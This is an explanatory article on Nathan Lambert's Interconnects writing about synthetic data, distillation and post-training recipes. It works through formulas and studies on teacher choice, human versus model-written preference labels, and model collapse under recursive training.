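# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects on synthetic data, distillation and model collapse

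## What are synthetic data and distillation?

Synthetic data is training data produced wholly or partly by an AI model. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Since about 2023, both have become routine in building large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can get training material this way faster and more cheaply than from human writers. Critics worry that models trained on other models' text will get worse, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors use their models as teachers.

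Nathan Lambert has written about these subjects since 2023 in Interconnects, a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers. He has also trained models professionally. After a doctorate at Berkeley, he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in May 2022. He wrote in the Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2* that he wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out and his blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) went viral. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, where he worked on Tülu, a series of openly documented recipes for turning raw language models into assistants, and Olmo, a family of models that Ai2 publishes with their training data and code. He left in June 2026 and now runs Trillium Labs, his "new post-training non-profit" (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*).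 He has also written a textbook on RLHF.

Lambert has a stake in this debate. Making synthetic data for Olmo 3 took millions of hours of processor time on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits. He concedes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that synthetic data from any model you don't own is arguably distillation, so a strict rule against distillation would have covered some of his own work. Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026) disclosed advising agreements with two companies, Arcee AI and Mercor, and he promised to quit if he felt unable to speak his mind. The newsletter's about page, Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, adds that both roles are paid. Arcee builds open-weight models (anyone can download and run them), so it gains if open developers are allowed to distill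 closed models. Mercor recruits human experts to produce training data and tests for AI labs, so it gains if synthetic data has limits. It is somewhat reassuring that the two interests favor different conclusions.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

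Post-training is what turns it into an assistant or an agent. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, takes OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, as the canonical recipe:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token, just as in pretraining.
2. Preference data and a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score.
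3. Reinforcement learning (RL). The language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores each, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

Later recipes kept these parts and changed the proportions. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, can often replace the reward model. Lambert's Tülu 3 team named this reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek made large-scale RL central to its R1 model. Lambert's same talk included an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL would rise from 5% to 55%.

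### Where synthetic data enters

In InstructGPT's recipe, people supplied the answers and the comparisons. A model can now do either job, and several others. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data "generated in some part from another AI model", a definition he calls very broad. It covers a question that a person wrote and a model answered, as well as a dataset made without any human involvement.

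Models write new prompts from a few seed examples, or make existing prompts harder. They write the answers used in SFT. They also supply labels, by choosing the better of two answers or by grading an answer during RL. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a model's label at under a cent. Models also filter out bad examples before training starts. Filtering is a borderline case of synthetic data, since a filter can shape a dataset without writing any of it.

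Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, combined two of these roles. Lambert considers it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using those principles, and the rewritten answers became SFT data. A model then read pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a given principle, which produced preference data without human labellers.

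### Two meanings of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to move what a large, slow model had learned into one small enough to serve many users. They started from the observation that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A model shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". An ordinary label gives only the right answer, so they trained the small model (the student) to match the large model's (the teacher's) full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

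A confident teacher makes this awkward, because the interesting probabilities are minute. One handwritten 2 might get a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The remedy was to divide the model's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before converting them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 20, which the researchers used for handwritten digits, odds of a million to one shrink to about two to one, and odds of a billion to one shrink to just under three to one. This makes the small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. A small network trained on plain labels made 146 errors on the test digits, and the large network made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In a further test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student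 still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after the researchers corrected one bias in the network, using a value they tuned on that same test set. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to other digits being 3s.

People now also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean collecting text from a stronger model and training a weaker one on it. This is what they mean when they say that a Chinese lab distilled Claude, though Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would describe it better. A 2016 paper on translation models by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush connects the two meanings. Matching the teacher's probabilities over every possible sentence is infeasible because there are exponentially many sentences, so Kim and Rush had the teacher generate one high-probability sentence and trained the student on that. The training procedure is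 the same as in SFT, except that a model writes the text.

Lambert says that the narrow, technical form of distillation is "not actually possible" with a closed model, one that a company offers only as a service, with its weights kept private. The student needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the service sends back text. His claim is slightly too strong as a universal statement, since OpenAI's interface has for some models returned probabilities, though only for a handful of the most likely tokens. A second obstacle is that comparing probabilities token by token usually requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies often don't. Even the looser form has become harder, because closed services now usually hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer.

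### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher/student) | ln(teacher) − ln(student) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sunny | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2355 | +0.34 |
| cloudy | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | −0.41 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | −0.69 |

The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

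D(teacher‖student) = Σ teacher(x) · ln( teacher(x) / student(x) )

The fourth column adds up to a divergence of about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, and distillation in the narrow sense adjusts the student to reduce it. At temperature 1, the training step moves each of the student's raw scores in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.2 upward for "sunny" and 0.1 downward for each of the others.

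A student trained only on the teacher's text gets one token instead of three probabilities. Seven times in ten the token is "sunny", and the push is +0.5 for "sunny", −0.3 for "cloudy" and −0.2 for "wet", which is the right direction but too big a step. One time in ten the token is "wet", and the push is +0.8 for "wet" and −0.5 for "sunny", which moves the student away from the teacher. Over many draws the pushes average exactly +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the same as when matching probabilities. Lambert derives the general result that SFT on the teacher's text minimises the same divergence as matching its probabilities. But a long passage hardly ever recurs word for word in a training set, so at most positions the student gets a single noisy draw instead of the teacher's full distribution.

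### Learning from the student's own text

Both methods so far share a weakness that researchers call exposure bias. The student is trained on text it didn't generate, usually the teacher's, but in use it has to continue its own text. Once it picks a poor token, the passage it is continuing is unlike its training data, which makes it more likely to pick another poor token.

If the student makes a mistake about once every 10,000 tokens and never recovers, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake. A mistake spoils half the answer on average, so the expected loss is about 50 tokens. Doubling the length doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of tokens it spoils, which raises the expected loss to about 200 tokens. The expected loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the length, whereas it would grow only in proportion to length if the student could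 recover after each mistake. Both results come from research on imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents to copy an expert. Lambert treats them as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

On-policy distillation addresses the problem directly by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. In the form Lambert presents, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's, shown in the last column of the table. If the student writes "sunny", the token scores +0.34 and training makes it more likely, while "wet" scores −0.69 and becomes less likely. An RL algorithm can use these scores in place of a reward. Ordinary RL often gives one score for an entire answer, so the algorithm has to work out which of several thousand tokens deserved it, whereas here every token has its own score. Because the student writes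 the text, the scores also cover the passages that follow a mistake, where the teacher's probabilities indicate how to recover. A student trained only on the teacher's good answers seldom sees such passages.

The average of the three scores, weighted by how often the student writes each token (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), is −0.092. This is the negative of the KL divergence with the models swapped, D(student‖teacher). Training to reduce D(teacher‖student) penalises the student for giving low probability to text the teacher might produce, so the student spreads its probability widely. Training to reduce D(student‖teacher) penalises the student for producing text that is unlikely under the teacher, so it tends to settle on the teacher's most likely answers and loses some variety. Lambert teaches that sampling from the student reverses the direction. That is true when the score uses only the sampled token,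 but developers who have the teacher's full probabilities can choose either direction on the student's text.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) did this in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and found that the best choice depended on the task. Their teacher was a T5 model, an early Google language model, with about 3 billion parameters, and their students had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged across the students, the gains over the starting model from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from the older distillation methods in summarising news, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic. These models are small by today's standards, and every student had already been through SFT. Agarwal and colleagues assume this, because the teacher can't usefully score a student's text if it is too poor.

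The method has since spread to much larger models, and some 2026 recipes use several teachers at once. The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given a hint, such as a note about a bug in its code, and a copy without the hint is trained to match the first copy's probabilities. Lambert reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly in this way. On-policy distillation always requires the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't generate. Labs can get these from their own models, and anyone can get them from an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model generally get only the text.

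## Why does Lambert call synthetic data central to post-training?

Lambert's case began with cost. In Interconnects' *Synthetic data*, from November 2023, he described two groups of developers who needed model-written text for different reasons. He thought the large labs would soon have trained on all the high-quality text on the internet, and that models a hundred times bigger would need vast amounts of synthetic or newly digitised data. Open developers couldn't afford annotators, since human data at the same scale cost thousands of times more. He expected big companies to spend over $10 million generating a dataset and open projects to spend about $10. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for pretraining text and the second is for a set of instructions and answers for SFT.

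Lambert argued that open developers had a lot to gain from training on GPT-4's outputs because their own models were far behind it. It's less clear how the leading labs could use a model's outputs to train a better one, since those outputs reflect what the model can already do. Lambert was more speculative here, but he was inclined to think that GPT-4's text would help to train GPT-5. He reasoned that most generated passages would still be new and would add more useful variety than bias, and that they only had to be better than the average Reddit comment. He offered no experiment to support this.

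### How models make instructions, preferences and critiques

In the same post, Lambert sorted synthetic data into three kinds of rising difficulty: instructions, preferences and critiques.

Self-Instruct, the method behind many early instruction datasets, starts from a small set of seed instructions. A language model writes new instructions that resemble them, a model answers each one, and developers run SFT on the results. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 such prompts. Making the prompts varied is the hard part. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA had another model list broad topics, then subtopics, then questions about each, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The model then rewrote the questions in more detail, because its first drafts were very short. The prompts were still too easy. When NVIDIA gave one model both synthetic prompts and real users' prompts, its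 answers to the synthetic ones scored higher for helpfulness.

Creating synthetic preference data requires a model that can judge answers. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. Developers can turn the ratings into pairs by taking the top answer as "chosen" and one of the other three as "rejected". A reward model trained only on this dataset matched people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. That beat the open reward models of the time by more than six points.

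Critiques are harder still, because the model has to find a fault and fix it. They make up the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Developers draw one principle at a time, such as "Is the answer encouraging violence?", and the model revises its latest answer to fit. After several rounds, only the prompt and the final version go into SFT. In the second stage, a model labels pairs of answers, marked A and B. With earlier models, developers could end the request with "The answer is:" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Newer judges usually write out their reasoning first.

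Lambert thought the second stage had overshadowed the first, and that people underrated how fiddly the method was. The principles have to be similar in length and mustn't overlap, and some produce data that makes training unstable. He also read Anthropic's papers as implying that much of this didn't work below about 50 billion parameters.

Progress on all three depended on how reliable the models were. The original ChatGPT model struggled even to return a single number from 1 to 10 in brackets, which made it a poor judge. By 2025, developers were using models to write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt, and a judge model then scored answers against it during RL. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric checks that there are exactly five and that each comes from a different culture and period. Lambert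 considers it established that rubrics improve models' scientific reasoning and factuality, where there is often no automatic way to check an answer.

### From cheaper to better

In *We aren't running out of training data* (Interconnects, May 2024), Lambert estimated the cost of generating text at pretraining scale. A trillion tokens from GPT-4o would cost a customer about $7.5 million at the half-price rate for bulk jobs, and he guessed that they would cost OpenAI at least $5 million. He thought this was probably 10 to 100 times cheaper than buying data. Generating as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3, 15 trillion, would have cost a little over $110 million at the customer's price. He also estimated that ChatGPT was already generating 10 billion tokens a day, and that a company like OpenAI could reach a trillion a day once its computing capacity had grown enough. These figures are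 rough, and he conceded that generating enough text didn't solve the problem of quality.

In June 2024, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data* that "direct distillation is still king," meaning that collecting a strong model's answers and training on them still worked very well. Many datasets advertised as containing GPT-4 answers used an old version of the model. The first GPT-4 was by then 100 points below GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models' answers. That gap means voters would prefer the newer model about 64% of the time, so just regenerating the old answers with a newer model could help a lot. He expected this to work for emails and summaries, but much less well for complicated maths and code, where even the best models still failed badly.

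By August 2024 he had stronger evidence, because Meta, NVIDIA and Apple had all published accounts of their post-training. Lambert compared them in Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* and found much the same loop in all three:

1. Collect preference labels and train a reward model.
2. Have models write several answers to each prompt, and keep those that the reward model scores highest.
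3. Run SFT on the surviving answers, then train on preferences.
4. Use the improved model to write the next round's answers.

Meta went through six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA went through four. Repeating the training this way makes sense only if models write better answers than annotators do, and Lambert thought they now did on most tasks. Each small improvement in the model then also improves the training data it writes. But he overstated the change when he told Interconnects readers that preference data was the only part that still came from humans. NVIDIA also used about 10,000 human-annotated examples for SFT, and Apple, by his own summary, had replaced human demonstrations only in some domains.

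### What happened when developers tried it

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, tested whether a small chat model could do without human annotation altogether. Lambert was a co-author. They took Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and ran SFT on dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written. Then they trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO adjusts the model to increase

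log σ( β · [ ln( p(chosen)/p₀(chosen) ) − ln( p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

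Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times the size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On a second test, AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher than Zephyr, with 92.7% against 90.6%. GPT-4 supplied Zephyr's preference labels and also graded MT-Bench, so Zephyr's score on that test may partly reflect training on GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues also found Zephyr much worse than closed models at maths and coding.

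Nemotron-4 340B was a far bigger attempt. Over 98% of its post-training data was synthetic, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half as preference data. NVIDIA used the preference half to train a reward model, which then ranked most of the synthetic pairs and filtered the synthetic dialogues. NVIDIA had first asked a language model to compare answers directly. But on the hard-to-distinguish pairs in a benchmark that Lambert helped to build, language-model judges were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. Because human annotations also shaped the synthetic data in this way, the 98% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model learned came from people.

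The finished model beat Llama 3 70B Instruct on Arena Hard, a test of chat ability, by 54.2 to 41.1, but lost to it on a programming test by 73.2 to 81.7. The two models differ in many other ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect of synthetic data. Lambert said in August 2024 that most people didn't think Nemotron's post-training was as strong as Llama 3.1's.

NVIDIA's work also bears on the objection from 2023. Its first teacher was Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model. The student outperformed this teacher and then generated the data for the next round, and NVIDIA concluded that a teacher doesn't limit how good its student can become. Lambert took this as a reason to stop doubting that weaker models can help train stronger ones. But the student had a better base model, so the teacher may only have needed to bring out abilities the student already had.

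Meanwhile, the datasets grew enormously. The token counts below are Lambert's rough figures, and the last column divides them by the number of examples.

| Dataset | Year | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | 10 million | about 200 |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 1 million | 500 million | about 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | about 8,000 |

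OpenThoughts 3 is larger than Tülu 3 almost entirely because its examples contain long reasoning traces. It's hard to imagine paying people to write 8,000 tokens of reasoning a million times. Preference labels also cost far more from people than from models, though on a smaller scale. NVIDIA's largest preference dataset for Nemotron had 300,000 examples. At Lambert's prices of at least $1 per human label and under $0.01 per model label, labelling them would cost at least $300,000 with people and less than $3,000 with a model.

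### What people still supply

Lambert doesn't think models can replace people everywhere. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Annotators disagree and make mistakes, but many of these errors cancel out over enough labels. A judge model repeats the same error, so more labels only reinforce it in the student model. Some judge models, for instance, favour their own answers over other models'.

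Synthetic answers can have quirks too. After a first round of SFT, Zephyr opened its replies with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even to a question about cleaning a car. Tunstall and colleagues cut the 1.47 million dialogues to about 200,000, partly to fix this.

The big labs seem to agree that human preferences are worth paying for. Lambert estimated that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment on Llama 3, said in an interview that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. Lambert reports in his textbook that labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences do about as well. He doesn't know why. Human data may give companies finer control over how their products behave, but he says nobody has studied this.

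Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried a compromise in which a model labels everything and people check only the hard cases. GPT-4o labelled the pairs in two existing datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then looked for pairs where its scores contradicted GPT-4o's label, which was probably wrong in those cases. They flipped the most strongly contradicted labels and used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. Then they gave the human labels extra weight, trained a new reward model and repeated the process.

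Human labels for 6% of the dialogues raised the reward model's agreement with people on unseen pairs to 89.6%, from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone. For summaries, human labels for 7% raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without any human labels, the same loop stopped improving at around 75% on both datasets.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the different sets of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won.

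| Source of labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |

GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement on dialogues but were almost as good as human ones on summaries, which supports Lambert's view that the right balance depends on the task. The mixture beat purely human labels, and Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filtered out some of the noise in the human data. The human labels came from the original datasets, so the study doesn't show how reliable annotators would be if they saw only hard cases.

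### The best model may not be the best teacher

In November 2023, Lambert's advice was to "always use the best model for generation". By June 2024, he doubted that one version of GPT-4 could be the right teacher for every task. In summer 2026, he wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He added that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, his former project, had found it very hard to switch their recipes to the strongest teachers.

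In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from the same sources, made a set of 31,600 examples from each model's answers, and trained the same student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. The scores are the student's averages over eight tests of maths, code and science.

| Teacher | Student trained on code questions | Student trained on maths questions |
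| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The student learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 23 points higher on JEEBench, which uses Indian engineering entrance exams. Smaller size doesn't explain QwQ-32B's advantage, since Phi-4, the smallest of the three, was by far the worst teacher.

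One possible explanation is that QwQ-32B and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the teacher's text may be closer to what the student would generate anyway. Lambert raised a related worry in June 2024, when he pointed out that phrases common in GPT-4's output might be so improbable under a Llama model that nobody could predict the effect of training on them. But this comparison of teachers used only one student, so it can't show whether the shared model family is the reason.

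Guha and colleagues also complicate Lambert's 2024 claim that filtering is the most important part of training. Choosing better questions raised scores by about 4 points for maths and 6 for code over a random selection, but removing bad answers didn't help. A student model trained only on maths answers that passed a check by GPT averaged 40.0, against 41.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size.

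### Why teachers are moving in-house

Lambert now expects SFT on outside models' answers to matter less. When most post-training was SFT, copying a strong model's answers supplied much of the improvement over the base model. In current recipes, SFT gets the model reasoning in roughly the right way, and then a long stretch of RL accounts for a growing share of the final performance. He still sees a use for outside models when a lab enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. A lab could collect similar prompts, have a leading model answer them, and use the answers for a first round of SFT. He stresses that a lot of work would remain after that.

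Lambert doesn't measure how much the contribution has shrunk, and the evidence from small models counts against his claim. Guha and colleagues trained their final OpenThoughts model, which has 7 billion parameters, by SFT alone on QwQ-32B's answers. It beat a slightly larger NVIDIA model trained with both SFT and RL by 2.1 points on average. Lambert's claim is more plausible for large models whose developers can afford a lot of RL.

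Distillation itself hasn't gone away, but labs increasingly distill their own models. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace this to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Timbers is a former colleague of Lambert's at Ai2. Xiaomi first ran SFT, then trained about six specialists in areas such as maths, code and search. A general student then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist scored each token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. In general form, training reduces

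Σₖ wₖ(prompt) · D(student‖teacherₖ)

where the weights wₖ add up to 1 and determine how much each teacher counts for a given prompt. For a maths problem, the maths specialist might get all the weight.

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released that June, both used more than ten teachers. Zhipu instead trained GLM-5 in successive stages of RL for reasoning, agentic work and general use, with distillation across the stages. Microsoft combined three specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 by plain SFT on their reasoning traces, followed by more RL.

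In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert gives two main reasons for the spread of specialist models. When a single RL run covers maths, code and agentic tasks, it eventually improves one at the expense of another. Separate specialists also let teams work in parallel, which is important in a large company.

That second advantage has a drawback. Because NVIDIA had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, it found that it couldn't simply merge teachers from very different training pipelines, probably because they had learned different styles of reasoning and so gave poor guidance on the student's text. Timbers said he hadn't seen clear evidence of how much on-policy distillation improves on SFT on the specialists' traces, and Lambert considers its importance at the frontier one of the main open questions about the new recipes.

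## Does training on model outputs make models worse?

When one model writes training data for the next, the next model can learn its mistakes. The best-known argument that this degrades models is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, which circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They call the process model collapse and consider it inevitable when models train indiscriminately on other models' output, even under nearly ideal conditions. A model first loses the rare cases in the original data, and later its outputs narrow until they hardly resemble that data.

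The main cause of model collapse is sampling, since any finite dataset leaves things out. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model writes 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't appear, a successor that estimates probabilities by counting words gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Errors can also add up if the model is too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or if training misses the best fit the model could reach.

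To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this over several generations. They measured perplexity, where a score of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data, but the models degraded only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of it. OPT-125m had scored 115 before training on the articles, so even the degraded models kept most of what they had learned. But their text was visibly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

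### The arithmetic of a closed loop

A bell curve shows how the narrowing works. Draw M numbers from the curve, estimate its mean and variance by maximum likelihood, draw M new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. On average,

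variance after n generations = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance

With M = 100, the variance falls by an average of 1% per generation, so about 37% remains on average after 100 generations. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

The theorem in *Nature* uses a variance estimate that divides by M − 1, which removes this bias. The average variance then never falls, but the variance in any single run goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and rises and falls of equal percentage shrink it. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With M = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations.

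Models collapse more slowly when each generation trains on more data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that a bell curve's spread vanishes in roughly as many generations as there are samples per generation. It also shows that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text, so a word that appeared five times could be gone within a few generations, while one that appeared a million times is safe for practical purposes. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) applied the word-counting model to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text. Taken at face value, the result implies that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Losing rare cases is therefore a much more realistic worry.

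### Lambert's reply

Lambert answers this briefly, in a June 2024 Interconnects passage headed "Filtering prevents collapse" and a paragraph in his textbook. In the Interconnects passage, he accepts that closed loops fail and says it "isn't a surprise" to him that models trained on their own output "go mad". He objects that academic projects may filter too little, and that developers "expand and accumulate data" rather than run one closed loop. He notes that Meta used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected text for Llama 3, and he cites NVIDIA's filtering with a reward model. He guesses that companies also keep their best human data in every round. He also asks whether anyone knows of papers that discuss this kind of filtering at length, so he is arguing mostly from companies' disclosures about their practice.

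Lambert is more confident in his textbook, where he writes that these failures are mostly associated with "self-training on unfiltered, repetitive, single-model outputs". He thinks developers can largely avoid them by using human data and varied teachers, removing duplicates, and applying strong quality filters. He concludes that frontier developers can and should use synthetic data at scale.

In 2023 he had gone further, arguing in Interconnects that GPT-4's text was varied enough to help its successor, and that synthetic data would improve models' knowledge of niche facts and languages because an obscure fact could appear several times in the training data rather than once. Shumailov and colleagues predict nearly the opposite. They and Lambert could both be right, depending on how developers generate the data. Random sampling from a model tends to lose rare facts, but a developer who prompts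 for them can make them more common, as long as the teacher model has learned them.

### What happens when developers keep the old data

Lambert's point about accumulation drew on research by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They studied a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to labels that the previous one had generated with fresh noise. When each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. When all the data accumulates, it is

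(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × the first model's error

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. A third scheme trains only on the newest model's output but generates more of it each time, to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

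| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

So accumulation keeps error from growing without limit, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But the synthetic data doesn't improve the models either. The hundredth model has a hundred times as much data as the first and is still 63% worse. With that much real data, its error would have been a hundredth of the first model's or less.

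The results were better in the language-model runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on test stories (the logarithm of perplexity) started at 1.82. With replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, while with accumulation it had fallen to 1.74 by the fourth. Making the replacement dataset grow slowed the increase but didn't stop it. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely words, raised the tenth-generation loss with replacement to 9.85, but the loss with accumulation stayed stable.

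These runs are a weak test of whether rare cases survive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in kindergarten-level English, so there was little unusual material to lose. The same researchers' experiment with photographs of faces is more worrying. Even with accumulation, error still rose, though slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation also requires every new model to train on a larger dataset than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead trained each model on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool of real and synthetic data. If every generation adds the same amount of data to the pool, only about a tenth of the tenth model's sample is real. Across five settings, including instruction-tuning and pretraining small language models, the loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with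 replacement, and it usually levelled off. The researchers also solved the bell-curve case for full accumulation. With 100 samples per generation, the variance settles at an average of 98.4% of its original value instead of going to zero.

### How much damage can a little synthetic data do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They found that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, and that simply mixing in real data doesn't fix it. By collapse they mean that adding more data eventually stops improving the model. In their simplest case, a linear model with d inputs and n training examples, the error is approximately

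σ² · d/n + p² · c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how wrong the synthetic labels are. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor.

The floor can be very low. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% synthetic share gives a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. A 30% share gives a floor of 0.09, which the ordinary error reaches at about 11 examples per input. The formula has no threshold at 1% or any other share, so the size of c² matters as much as the share.

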